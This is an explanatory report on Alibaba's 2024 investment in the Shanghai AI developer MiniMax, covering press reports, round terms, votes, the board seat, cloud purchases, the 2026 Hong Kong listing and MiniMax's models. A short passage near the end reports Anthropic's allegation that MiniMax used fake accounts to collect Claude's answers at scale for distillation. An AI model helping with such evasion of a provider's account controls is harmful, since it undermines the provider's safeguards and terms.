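# Alibaba's 2024 investment in the Chinese AI developer MiniMax

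## The two companies and the reports of March 2024

In March 2024 Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, led a funding round for MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of foundation models. These are large AI models trained on broad data and used for many tasks; the best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. The round eventually raised $654.0 million and valued MiniMax at $2,554 million, including the new money. In 2024 outsiders had to rely on press reports and unnamed sources. The figures became public only when MiniMax prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong, where trading began in January 2026.

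Alibaba was investing in a company that competed with its own AI models and needed a great deal of computing power, which Alibaba sells. This raises the question of what Alibaba got for its money besides shares. Another question is how it approached safety commitments, the public promises some AI developers make to test for serious risks, limit them or report on them. An investor on this scale might press for such promises, discourage them or take no interest.

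### MiniMax in early 2024

Yan Junjie started MiniMax in 2021 with other former employees of SenseTime, a Chinese company known for computer vision (software that recognises faces and objects in images). Yan had been a vice president of SenseTime and deputy dean of its research institute, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba Leads Funding for Large-Scale Model Startup MiniMax*. MiniMax had its first text model, abab1, in April 2022 and had reached abab6 by January 2024.

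The newer model, abab6, used a design called mixture of experts. The network contains many smaller networks, the "experts", and a routing component picks a few of them for each piece of text. This lets the developer make the model much larger without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer. EqualOcean's Xiaoran Zhang (2024), in *Alibaba Led the Financing of Large Model Startup MiniMax*, called abab6 the first large language model of this kind in China.

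MiniMax sold access to its models to other companies. Its users included the word processor WPS and the lifestyle-sharing platform Xiaohongshu, according to the news site TechNode (Dong, 2024). Kingsoft was working with both MiniMax and Baidu's Ernie Bot on office software, and Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that the feedback seemed to favour MiniMax (Liu and Ye, 2023). Chai found this surprising given Baidu's standing, and added that the work was at an early stage.

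The other half of MiniMax's business was companion apps. In October 2022 it launched Glow, which let people invent virtual characters, give them a life story and chat with them about anything from relationships to hair loss. Glow disappeared from Chinese app stores in 2023. MiniMax brought the idea back as Talkie for users abroad in June 2023 and as Xingye for users in China that September.

MiniMax's revenue for 2023 was 24 million yuan, or about $3.3 million, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). A valuation of $2.5 billion is roughly 750 times that, so investors in the 2024 round were paying almost entirely for what they thought the company might become.

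MiniMax already had well-known backers. miHoYo, the maker of the video game *Genshin Impact*, invested at the start, and Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* also lists the venture investors Yunqi Capital, IDG, GL Ventures and Future Capital as early participants. In June 2023 Liu and Ye reported that MiniMax was close to raising more than $250 million at a valuation of about $1.2 billion, and that the new investors included an entity linked to Tencent, the social media and gaming company. Tencent also has a large cloud business, so one of Alibaba's main competitors was already a shareholder when Alibaba invested.

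### Alibaba as a cloud seller, a competitor and an investor

Cloud companies rent out computing power, and AI developers are unusually good customers because they need a lot of it to train large models and to answer users' questions. Joseph Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, had claimed that its cloud unit already hosted half of China's generative AI firms and served about 80% of the country's technology companies. Bloomberg's Jane Zhang (2024) reported the claim in *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets* and noted that Alibaba was trying to revive the unit.

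Alibaba also developed its own AI models. Its cloud division had opened the Tongyi Qianwen model family, now better known as Qwen, to the public in September 2023. This put Alibaba in direct competition with MiniMax for business customers. Alibaba was also adding the model to its own shopping, entertainment and logistics services.

Alibaba was returning to investing after a long absence, having been one of the most active technology investors in China until a government clampdown began in 2020. Tsai and the chief executive, Eddie Wu, both former deal-makers, took over from Daniel Zhang in 2023 to turn the company round. Wu told employees that September that the group would concentrate on users and AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba said to lead new financing round for Chinese AI firm MiniMax*. On 5 March 2024, the day that Bloomberg reported the MiniMax deal, China's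 internet regulator published a long column on its WeChat account in which Wu backed the government's push to lead in AI and pledged to invest in the field. Bloomberg considered its publication a rare public endorsement for a chief executive.

By then Alibaba held stakes in the competing developers Zhipu, Baichuan, 01.AI and, since a $1 billion round a few weeks earlier, Moonshot AI. Dong thought Alibaba was investing widely because it was unsure which developer would win. EqualOcean's Zhang thought that links to all the leading developers might help Alibaba's cloud business compete later on. These explanations are broadly compatible, since a cloud company with a stake in every serious contender does not need to predict the winner. But both are the reporters' interpretations, and neither article quotes Alibaba giving such a reason.

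### How a venture round works

A young company without profits raises money by selling new shares, usually in several funding rounds as it grows. The US securities regulator's staff glossary defines a funding round as raising money from investors on the same or similar terms within a specific time period (SEC, 2024).

One investor usually leads a funding round. The lead typically puts in the most money, sets the initial terms and coordinates talks with the other investors, who tend to accept those terms, according to the Open University's *The Role of the Lead Investor*. Leads often take an active part in governing the company afterwards. No rule requires any of this, and the largest contribution can be well under half of the total.

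Investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry special rights. The most important is the liquidation preference, a right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. Suppose investors pay $600 million for 24% of a company, with a preference of one times their money, and the company later sells for only $1 billion. They receive $600 million instead of the $240 million that 24% of ordinary shares would bring, and the ordinary shareholders divide what is left. This is one reason to be careful with headline valuations, which apply the price of the best-protected shares to all the others.

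A valuation also comes in two versions. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new investment, and the post-money valuation adds the new money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The SEC glossary gives the example of an investor who offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. If the valuation is pre-money, the company is worth $1.25 million after the investment and the investor owns 20%. If it is post-money, the investor owns 25%. So readers can't calculate the size of a stake from a news story that gives a valuation without saying which kind it is.

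A funding round can close in stages. At the first closing, the parties sign, the investors pay and the company issues the shares. Many agreements then allow "subsequent closings", in which later investors buy the same shares under the same documents. Gunderson's *Venture Financing Process*, a guide from an American law firm, gives the usual window for these as 45 to 90 days, often with a cap on the extra money so that the lead investor's percentage does not shrink too far. A round can therefore have firm commitments from some investors before its total is settled, as MiniMax's did when the press learned of it.

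### Who reported what

The first report came from China Star Market, the site of the *STAR Market Daily*, a Chinese outlet that covers technology companies. Both Dong and the South China Morning Post credit it with the story, and Dong repeated its caution that the financing was not yet final. Pandaily ran what looks like an English version of the same account. It cited people familiar with the matter, called Alibaba the "core lead investor", and gave no figure, saying only that the sum would be large and similar to Moonshot's. A brief from the Hong Kong broker uSMART, *據報阿里(09988.HK)領投通用大模型初創MiniMax新一輪融資*, also relayed mainland media reports but described Alibaba as *among* the core lead investors, which leaves some doubt about whether Alibaba led alone.

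On 5 March, Bloomberg reporter Zhang wrote, citing people familiar with the matter, that Alibaba was leading a funding round of at least $600 million for MiniMax at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion. One of them said that Alibaba and HongShan, the venture firm formerly called Sequoia China, had committed to the financing. Another named Tencent, IDG Capital and Hillhouse as existing backers. The sources also warned that the terms could still change because MiniMax was negotiating with more investors.

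The South China Morning Post had its own sources, two investors who asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to speak to the media. One said that Alibaba was leading the round, and the other said that it would value MiniMax at more than $2 billion. The paper relied on Bloomberg for the $600 million figure. The article shows no sign of privileged access to the deal, even though Alibaba owns the paper. It gives a vaguer valuation than Bloomberg's, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the paper's request for comment.

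Most other coverage added no new evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax raises $600M at $2.5B valuation* (2024) and The Standard's *Alibaba leads US600m AI financing round* repeated Bloomberg's account, and The Edge Malaysia (2024) ran a shorter version of Bloomberg's text. Reuters did its own reporting on the 2023 round but does not seem to have done so for this one. EqualOcean cited Reuters for the 2023 round and unnamed media reports for the 2024 round.

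The number of headlines is a poor guide to how well each fact was sourced. Three newsrooms reported from their own sources that Alibaba led the round, though those sources may not all have been different people. Two newsrooms gave compatible valuations, one above $2.5 billion and the other above $2 billion. Only Bloomberg reported the $600 million figure. Some caution about it was sensible in March 2024, because people close to a company that is still looking for investors may have reason to make a round sound large and nearly done. The final total later confirmed the figure.

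Neither Bloomberg nor the South China Morning Post specified whether its valuation was pre-money or post-money. An investment of $600 million would buy 24% of MiniMax if Bloomberg's $2.5 billion was post-money and about 19% if it was pre-money. The Moonshot deal suggests it was post-money. Osawa and Liu, of The Information, reported that Moonshot's round was $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.5 billion, while Bloomberg's valuation for the same round was about $2.5 billion, which is the sum of the two.

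### What the reports left open

The largest gap in the reports was how much Alibaba itself had invested. Pandaily came closest, reporting that most of the funds in the Moonshot and MiniMax rounds came from Alibaba. But EqualOcean's Zhang put Alibaba's investment in Moonshot at $800 million, which alone is about half of the two rounds combined. If Pandaily meant the combined total, its statement could be true even if Alibaba supplied only a small part of MiniMax's $600 million.

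No one reported how Alibaba was paying, either. In the Moonshot deal, part of its contribution reportedly took the form of computing power. Pandaily and Dong both described that arrangement, but neither extended it to MiniMax, so any suspicion that Alibaba had done the same there rested on analogy. Cloud companies sometimes invest partly in cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time, instead of cash. The difference matters to the recipient, because it can spend cash on salaries or on any supplier's computers but can spend credits only with the investor.

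The conditions were also unknown. Bloomberg, the South China Morning Post and Pandaily mention no board seat or special voting rights for Alibaba, no promise by MiniMax to buy Alibaba's cloud services, and no terms on how MiniMax should test or release its models. These omissions are weak evidence either way, since the sources were describing a deal still under negotiation and reporters on a funding story ask first about the price. Alibaba, MiniMax and HongShan had no immediate comment for Bloomberg.

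## What the filings show about the money and Alibaba's control

### The terms of the round

MiniMax calls the Alibaba-led round Series Pre-B in the funding history it disclosed in December 2025. The investors signed the last share purchase agreement on 15 March 2024, ten days after Bloomberg's report, and paid $654.0 million at $10.46 a share. The pre-money valuation was $1.9 billion and the post-money valuation was $2.554 billion, so the valuation Bloomberg reported was post-money. Together, the investors in the round received 25.6% of the company.

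The last payment arrived on 19 February 2025, eleven months after the last signature. By then MiniMax had already signed agreements for its next round at a higher price. MiniMax gives no reason for the delay. Some investors may have paid in instalments, or Chinese funds may have needed time to get permission to send money abroad to MiniMax's parent company in the Cayman Islands.

| Round | Last agreement | Last payment | Price per share | Raised ($m) | Pre-money ($m) | Post-money ($m) |
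|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | 2 Dec 2021 | 27 Dec 2021 | $1.69 | 31.0 | 169.0 | 200.0 |
| Pre-A | 29 Mar 2022 | 11 Apr 2022 | $4.22 | 50.0 | 500.0 | 550.0 |
| A | 4 May 2023 | 14 Dec 2023 | $6.91 | 257.0 | 900.0 | 1,157.0 |
| A+ | 6 Jul 2023 | 13 Jul 2023 | $8.81 | 50.0 | 1,550.0 | 1,600.0 |
| **Pre-B** | 15 Mar 2024 | 19 Feb 2025 | $10.46 | 654.0 | 1,900.0 | 2,554.0 |
| Pre-B+ | 4 Dec 2024 | 20 Jun 2025 | $12.28 | 123.5 | 3,000.0 | 3,123.5 |
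| Pre-B++ | 16 Aug 2025 | 19 Aug 2025 | $15.14 | 390.4 | 3,850.0 | 4,240.4 |

The seven rounds raised about $1.56 billion, 42% of it in Series Pre-B. MiniMax's post-money valuation rose by 60% between July 2023 and March 2024, but its price per share rose by only 19%. New cash from the round accounted for $654 million of the $954 million increase in valuation. Investors had raised their estimate of the existing business by the other $300 million. MiniMax attributes the rise in share price to the launch of its companion app Xingye, its first speech model and abab6.

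MiniMax was also slow to spend the money. By December 2025 it had used about 30% of all the money it had raised, or roughly $470 million. The four rounds before Series Pre-B had brought in $388 million, so if MiniMax spent its funds in the order they arrived, it had used only about $80 million of the 2024 money. It planned to spend the rest on cloud services, staff and marketing. The round seems to have added a large reserve more than it met an urgent need.

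### How much Alibaba probably paid

MiniMax lists the number of shares each investor held but not what each investor paid. Alibaba's amount therefore has to come from a calculation. Its subsidiary Alisoft China Holding held 38,247,987 preferred shares in December 2025. If Alibaba bought all of them in Series Pre-B, then:

38,247,987 shares × $10.46 = about $400 million

$400 million ÷ $654 million = 61% of the round

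$400 million ÷ $2,554 million = 15.66% of the company

MiniMax also gives Alibaba's stake in late June 2024 as 15.66%. The match confirms that Alibaba already had its whole holding by then and bought nothing in the two later rounds. It does not confirm the price, because the percentage depends on how many shares Alibaba held, not on what it paid for them. Alibaba could in principle have bought some of the shares from earlier investors for less.

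Better evidence that Alibaba paid the Series Pre-B price is that its shares would have cost very close to $400 million at that price. One of the two companies through which the games developer miHoYo invested held 1,912,399 shares, within a few shares of one twentieth of Alibaba's holding. Those would have cost $20.0 million at the same price. miHoYo finished paying for its investment on 3 September 2024, when payments for the round were still coming in. The simplest explanation is that Alibaba invested $400 million and miHoYo $20 million.

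HongShan was the only other investor that press reports tied to the round. It held 3.81% of MiniMax in December 2025, but MiniMax does not break that stake down by round.

If Alibaba invested $400 million, that would settle the doubt about Pandaily's report, because Alibaba would have supplied most of the money in MiniMax's round, considered on its own. MiniMax reports the "total consideration received" without separating cash from other forms of payment, so the figures don't rule out cloud credits.

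Alibaba placed its MiniMax shares in Alisoft China, the holding company for several Chinese subsidiaries that mainly run its cloud business. This hints that Alibaba saw MiniMax as part of its cloud strategy, though it may have chosen Alisoft China for tax or legal reasons.

### Votes

Alibaba owned 13.66% of MiniMax in December 2025 but had 3.64% of the votes, because the founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one. MiniMax adopted this weighted voting structure in July 2023, eight months before Alibaba signed its investment deal.

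The share counts in *Share Capital*, a chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus, show where the 3.64% comes from. There were 85.76 million Class B shares, 22.89 million Class A shares and 171.41 million preferred shares:

total votes = (85.76 million × 10) + 22.89 million + 171.41 million = 1,051.9 million

Alibaba's share of the votes = 38.25 million ÷ 1,051.9 million = 3.64%

Companies controlled by Yan Junjie held about 75% of the votes with 28% of the equity. His co-founder Yun Yeyi held nearly 7% more. Alibaba was the largest outside shareholder, with nearly twice the stake of the next largest, but all the outside investors together could not have outvoted Yan on an ordinary resolution.

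Hong Kong's listing rules make an exception for five "reserved matters", on which every share has one vote. These are changes to the company's constitution, changes to the rights of a class of shares, the choice of independent directors, the choice of auditors, and a voluntary winding-up. Alibaba's share of the vote on these matters equals its stake. This makes Alibaba a useful ally for other shareholders resisting a change to the constitution, for example, but its stake is still far from a majority. The reserved matters do not include what MiniMax builds, whom it sells to or how it tests its models.

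### Rights before the listing

Votes were not the main protection for MiniMax's early investors. They also had contractual rights, most of which concern money:

- a liquidation preference over ordinary shareholders
- redemption rights, which let an investor require the company to buy back its shares in agreed circumstances
- pre-emptive rights to buy into new share issues, and so avoid dilution
- rights of first refusal and co-sale, which apply when another shareholder wants to sell
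- information rights, typically to accounts and budgets
- the right to appoint directors

MiniMax describes these as the rights of its investors in general and does not say which investor had which. It introduces the list with "including but not limited to", so there may have been others, such as a veto over major decisions like a sale of the company. Investors in preferred shares often negotiate such a veto, but MiniMax does not mention one.

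All these rights ended when MiniMax listed in January 2026. The preferred shares became ordinary Class A shares, one for one. Alibaba gave up its priority over ordinary shareholders and received shares it could sell on the open market.

### The board seat

Chen Yingjie, managing director of Alibaba's strategic investment department, is a non-executive director of MiniMax. In August 2026 the nine-member board had four executive directors, three independent directors and two non-executives. The other non-executive was Liu Wei of miHoYo, which had less than half of Alibaba's stake, so Alibaba's seat was not an unusual concession to the biggest investor.

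MiniMax had told the stock exchange that Alisoft China "has no involvement in our daily operations and management". This is compatible with Chen's role, because non-executive directors do not run the business. But they do see its plans and budgets before outsiders, question the executives and vote on the board's decisions. Before the listing, information rights could have given Alibaba some of the same knowledge directly. The statement is therefore best read as meaning only that Alibaba did not manage MiniMax. Alibaba was still well placed to know what the managers were doing and to object.

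MiniMax also had a reason to stress that Alibaba was independent. Hong Kong's rules for listing young technology companies call for substantial backing from "sophisticated independent investors", meaning experienced investors who are independent of the company's insiders. MiniMax named Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG and Tencent, and expected the four to hold at least 15% between them after the listing. Without Alibaba, the other three held less than 12% even before the listing diluted them, so MiniMax needed Alibaba to count as independent. It also argued that the two companies had done business before the investment and that they dealt on normal commercial terms.

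Alibaba also competes with MiniMax through its Qwen models, so Chen is a competitor's employee on MiniMax's board. This makes sharing information with the board more sensitive. MiniMax declared in an August circular to shareholders, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), that no director or close associate of a director had an interest in a competing business. Presumably the rules do not count Chen's job at Alibaba as such an interest.

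The seat is also less secure than it was because Alibaba no longer has a contractual right to appoint a director. The election of a non-executive director is not a reserved matter, so the founders' shares carry their full ten votes each. In practice, Chen can stay on the board only as long as Yan agrees.

### Where Alibaba can and cannot vote

Two of the resolutions at MiniMax's shareholders' meeting on 15 September 2026 raised the limits on business between MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company. Alibaba had to abstain because these were connected transactions, which are deals between a company and a large shareholder or other insider. Chen had already abstained when the board approved them. Both resolutions passed with more than 99.9% of the votes, according to MiniMax's announcement of the results, *于2026年9月15日（星期二）举行的股东特别大会的投票表决结果* (2026). Holders of one-vote shares backed them almost as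 unanimously as the founders did, so Yan's extra votes did not decide the outcome.

Another resolution let the directors issue new shares equal to 20% of the existing total. This time Yan had to abstain, and Alibaba's 39.7 million shares made up nearly 13% of the votes the remaining shareholders could cast. The proposal received 9.2 million votes against, so Alibaba did not vote all its shares against it, although the new shares could reduce its stake from 11.36% to 9.46%.

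Hong Kong's rules treat a shareholder with at least 10% as a "substantial shareholder", so MiniMax has to publish its dealings with Alibaba and put the larger ones to a vote. If Alibaba's stake fell to 9.46%, MiniMax might no longer have to do either.

### The January 2026 listing

MiniMax opened its share offer on 31 December 2025, with 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each. Demand was so strong that it charged the top price and sold more shares than planned. Retail investors applied for more than 1,830 times the shares available to them, and the price rose by as much as 91% on 9 January 2026, the first day of trading, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026).

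After issuing more shares to meet the extra demand, MiniMax received about HK$5.3 billion (roughly $680 million) net of costs. This is close to what Series Pre-B raised, but MiniMax gave up only about 11% of the company for it, compared with 26% in 2024.

Alibaba bought more shares in the offer. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* lists it among 14 cornerstone investors, who commit in advance to buy a set amount at the final price. Together they committed about $349 million. Alibaba later held 39,662,627 shares, 1,414,640 more than before the listing. At HK$165 a share, the additional shares would have cost almost exactly $30 million, which was probably Alibaba's commitment. This was a small addition to its original $400 million and did not offset the dilution from the new shares, so its stake fell from 13.66% to about 12.6%.

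### The stake since the listing

MiniMax's market value had fallen from a peak of HK$410 billion to about HK$100 billion by early July 2026, according to a headline on *#MiniMax 新聞*, a page on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. On those figures, Alibaba's stake was worth around US$6.6 billion at the peak and US$1.6 billion in July.

Alibaba could not have sold all its shares near the peak share price, because the sophisticated investors had to keep at least half of their combined holdings for six months after the listing. This lock-up ended on 9 July. *MiniMax解禁在即 阿里、米哈游两大战略股东表示长期看好* (东方财富网, 2026) reported that in June Alibaba and miHoYo had said they were confident in MiniMax's long-term prospects and would stay with the company. Large shareholders have an obvious interest in calming the market before a lock-up ends, but Alibaba still held the same 39,662,627 shares on 21 August and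 at the September meeting.

MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion, or about $2 billion, in July through new shares and convertible bonds. Hsiao (2026) reported in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* that the end of the lock-up was setting off fresh selling at the time. The 35.6 million new shares reduced Alibaba's stake to 11.36%. Its share of the votes stayed at about 3.7%, partly because five million of the founders' shares had lost their extra votes at the listing. MiniMax's monthly return to the exchange, *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026), shows that it had issued a few million more shares by the end of October. If Alibaba's holding was unchanged, its stake was then about 11.25%. The bondholders can also exchange their bonds for 19.4 million shares, which would reduce Alibaba's stake to below 10.7%.

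MiniMax's shares traded at HK$314 ($40.07) on 27 August, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). At that price Alibaba's holding was worth about $1.59 billion, 3.7 times the roughly $430 million it had probably paid in total. This gain is unrealised, and the value can change quickly. On 3 December 2026 the shares rose 19% after MiniMax released its M4 model.

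## Computing power and MiniMax's place among Chinese developers

### What MiniMax bought from Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba could also profit from MiniMax by selling it computing power. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, drawing on the prospectus, noted that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. It therefore rents computers to train its models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. In 2024 this cost $166.6 million, more than five times its revenue.

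MiniMax had used Alibaba Cloud since 2022, two years before the investment. The table compares its purchases from Alibaba Cloud with its total cloud costs, which are the sum of the training and inference costs in *Financial Information*, a chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus.

| Period | Bought from Alibaba Cloud ($m) | All cloud costs ($m) | Alibaba's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.04 | 4.1 | 1% |
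| 2023 | 3.1 | 51.3 | 6% |
| 2024 | 10.0 | 166.6 | 6% |
| January to September 2025 | 58.3 | 180.4 | 32% |

Alibaba's share of MiniMax's cloud spending did not change in 2024, the year it invested. MiniMax's cloud costs rose by $115 million that year, but only about $7 million of the increase went to Alibaba. MiniMax's spending with Alibaba jumped to $75.9 million in 2025, and it spent almost as much, $75.6 million, in the first six months of 2026.

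MiniMax compares the 2025 figure with its research and development spending of $252.8 million, a ratio of 30%, up from 5% in 2024. The ratio is rough because research spending includes salaries and leaves out the computing that serves customers.

The low spending in 2024 makes it unlikely that Alibaba required MiniMax to move its computing to Alibaba at once. It doesn't rule out a looser promise to do so later, for example when contracts with other suppliers ran out. MiniMax says it needed more computing power, compared several suppliers and chose Alibaba for its prices, technical compatibility and stable service. That may well be true, but MiniMax also had to persuade the stock exchange that it dealt with its largest outside shareholder on normal terms.

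Other companies supplied most of the computing power in 2024. MiniMax paid its largest supplier $72.8 million that year, seven times what it paid Alibaba. The prospectus identifies suppliers only by letter, so it does not show whether Tencent, another shareholder with a large cloud business, was one of them. ChinaTalk counted five Chinese companies and two based in Singapore among the suppliers.

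By 2025 Alibaba was probably MiniMax's largest supplier, though the filings are inconsistent. They list purchases of $58.3 million from Alibaba Cloud in the first nine months of the year, but only $54.9 million from the largest supplier. The second figure may be lower because it counts Alibaba's subsidiaries separately.

### Whether Alibaba paid in cloud credits

Alibaba reportedly paid for part of its stake in Moonshot with computing power, but none of the reports on the MiniMax round described such an arrangement. MiniMax's accounts offer a way to check for one. Any computing credits it had used should appear among its purchases from Alibaba, while unused credits would leave it with less cash than its fundraising and losses imply.

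Between January 2024 and September 2025, MiniMax bought $68.3 million of services from Alibaba Cloud. If that figure includes services paid for with credits, MiniMax can't have used more than $68.3 million in credits by then, about a sixth of the $400 million that Alibaba probably invested.

For unused credits, the calculation starts with the $1,556 million that MiniMax had raised in its seven funding rounds. Its losses from 2022 to September 2025 came to $532 million, leaving out mainly accounting charges that use no cash. If every investor had paid in cash, MiniMax should have had roughly this much left:

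$1,556 million − $532 million = $1,024 million

Yicai Global put MiniMax's cash balance at almost $1.1 billion, including $360 million in cash and cash equivalents. If Alibaba had paid $200 million in credits and MiniMax had used them for all $68.3 million of its purchases, the expected balance would be about $892 million, some $200 million below the reported figure.

The test isn't exact, because MiniMax had also issued convertible bonds, which it repaid before the listing, and borrowed money or unpaid bills could have raised the balance. A small payment in credits would be hard to detect this way, but one worth about half of Alibaba's investment looks unlikely.

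Some of Alibaba's money returned to it as cloud revenue. MiniMax's cloud purchases from Alibaba totaled about $165 million from 2022 to June 2026, or 41% of what Alibaba probably invested in 2024. Alibaba's profit on those sales would be smaller, since it has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity.

### The higher limits of August 2026

MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud signed two agreements on 29 December 2025, shortly before the listing. MiniMax buys cloud services under one, and Alibaba pays under the other to use MiniMax's models through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. MiniMax says the companies negotiated the agreements separately and that neither agreement depends on the other.

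Each agreement has annual caps, which limit how much business the companies can do under it in a year. In August 2026 they agreed to raise them:

| Cap ($m) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, old | 115 | 125 | 135 | 375 |
| Cloud services, new | 300 | 400 | 500 | 1,200 |
| API services, old | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.15 |
| API services, new | 7.5 | 22.0 | 33.0 | 62.5 |

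TechNode's *MiniMax raises Alibaba Cloud spending ceiling to $1.2 billion* (2026) correctly called the larger total a ceiling, because MiniMax has not promised to spend it. To reach the 2026 cap, MiniMax would have to buy $224 million of services in the second half of the year, three times as much as in the first half. Shareholders approved both increases on 15 September.

The old cloud cap had become too tight, since MiniMax had used 66% of it by the end of June. The new one depends largely on the money MiniMax raised in July. MiniMax plans to spend $1,620.7 million of that on AI infrastructure and research by the end of 2027, or $92.6 million a month. It does not publish the full calculation behind the $300 million cap, but its figures suggest something like this:

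- $75.6 million already spent in the first half of 2026
- another $75.6 million if that pace continued in the second half
- $152.8 million from the new money, if Alibaba received 30% of $92.6 million a month for five and a half months

The total is $304 million. If MiniMax set the cap roughly this way, it expects Alibaba's share of its spending to stay near the 2025 level, and the increase comes from a much larger budget. For 2027 and 2028 it assumed further growth of 33% and 25%.

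MiniMax's staff must compare Alibaba's prices with those of at least two independent suppliers before a new purchase, and they repeat the comparison twice a year for the main services. These comparisons matter to other shareholders because Alibaba would gain more from overcharging MiniMax than it would lose through its 11% stake.

Alibaba buys far less from MiniMax than it sells to it. Its purchases of API services fell from $41,376 in 2023 to $33,284 in 2024, the year it invested, then rose to $341,244 in 2025 and $501,704 in the first half of 2026. In those six months, MiniMax paid Alibaba about $150 for every dollar it received. The new caps allow for a ratio of about 15 to 1 in 2028. MiniMax expects Alibaba to use its speech models in digital media and its text models in business software.

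### Why Alibaba backed several developers

EqualOcean put Alibaba's investment in Moonshot at $800 million. With about $400 million for MiniMax, Alibaba would have committed about $1.2 billion to two young developers within a few weeks. It already held stakes in Zhipu, Baichuan and 01.AI.

The most commonly suggested motive for the investment is winning cloud customers, and MiniMax's purchases of Alibaba's cloud services since 2025 fit it. So far, though, Alibaba has gained far more from the shares. At the August 2026 price, its holding was worth almost $1.2 billion more than it had probably paid, while its cloud sales to MiniMax came to $165 million before costs. That could change if MiniMax spends anything close to the new caps or if its share price falls.

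The investments also spread Alibaba's risk, though the companies it has backed compete with each other for customers and capital. MiniMax and Zhipu were both preparing to list on the Chinese mainland by June 2026, and China Daily expected them to compete there too.

The stake is a partial hedge for Alibaba, whose own Qwen models compete with MiniMax's. When a business chooses MiniMax over Qwen, Alibaba still owns part of the company that won the sale, and it may also sell the computing power used to run MiniMax's models. Alibaba's plans to use MiniMax's speech models suggest it does not see Qwen as a replacement for everything MiniMax makes.

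### What the money did for MiniMax

MiniMax had raised $388 million before the 2024 round and lost about $101 million in 2022 and 2023, again excluding charges that were mostly non-cash. This left roughly $287 million at the start of 2024, and it lost $244 million that year. Without new money, it would have ended the year with about $43 million, enough for two months at its 2025 rate of loss. So MiniMax did not urgently need the round when the investors signed, but it could not have kept up its spending for long without this or similar funding.

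The estimate slightly favors MiniMax, because some of its 2024 income came from investing the new money. MiniMax made $36.2 million from interest and investment gains that year, more than the $30.5 million it earned from its AI business.

MiniMax's spending on cloud services for training tripled in 2024, from $47.2 million to $140.6 million. Its spending on promotion almost quadrupled, from $22.0 million to $84.9 million, as it advertised its apps. Average monthly users rose from 3.1 million to 19.1 million, and revenue grew almost ninefold. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax cut promotion spending by about 30%, while its user numbers continued to grow.

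MiniMax began spending much faster after its listing in January 2026. It had used only about 30% of the money from its private rounds by December 2025, but by 21 August 2026 it had spent 74% of what the listing raised, including the entire HK$2.6 billion (about $340 million) set aside for AI infrastructure. It had expected the listing money to last until the end of 2030. MiniMax now plans to spend $92.6 million a month from its July fundraising, a rate that would use up the entire $654 million round of 2024 in seven months.

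MiniMax's revenue rose from $79.0 million in all of 2025 to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). But it lost $358 million in those six months, and its purchases from Alibaba Cloud equalled 65% of its revenue. It still depends on investors, which helps explain the plan for a mainland listing.

### MiniMax's models since abab6

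MiniMax's main text model at the time of the 2024 round was abab6. Text-01 followed in January 2025 and M1 in June. M1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. MiniMax designed M1's successor, M2, for programming and for agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. The company also developed video, speech and music models, and its video service Hailuo AI brought in almost a third of revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

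New versions came quickly after the listing. MiniMax (2026) said that M2.5, released that February, set a record on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. M3 still uses the mixture-of-experts design of abab6. It has about 428 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. MiniMax says that, with a million tokens of context, M3 needs a twentieth of the computation per token that M2 did. This lowers the cost of each answer, which matters because MiniMax rents its computers.

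Developers choose which test results to publicise, so these claims do not establish how MiniMax compares with its rivals. In 2024, MiniMax ranked tenth in the world among foundation model companies by revenue, with 0.3% of the market. Among companies that do little besides developing such models, it ranked fourth.

MiniMax's progress may also come partly from training on a competitor's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, alleged that MiniMax had used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale to train its own models. Anthropic made similar allegations against Moonshot and DeepSeek. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic can see how accounts use Claude but not what happens inside MiniMax, and it has a commercial interest in the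 dispute. If the allegation is true, MiniMax's recent results are weaker evidence of what its investors' money and its own research achieved.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

One argument for funding rounds like the one in 2024 is that they kept Chinese developers competing when training cost far more than they could earn. In 2024, for example, MiniMax spent 4.6 times its revenue on cloud services for training alone.

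DeepSeek, by contrast, had no backing from a cloud company. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer financed it, and its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. MiniMax spent 25 times that amount on training in 2024.

But the two figures measure different things. DeepSeek's covers one successful run at an assumed rental price for the chips, while MiniMax's covers a year of experiments, failed attempts and finished models of several kinds. DeepSeek also had access to large computing clusters that High-Flyer had paid for. Its success is good evidence that a developer could do without Alibaba, but it doesn't show that one could succeed without any wealthy backer.

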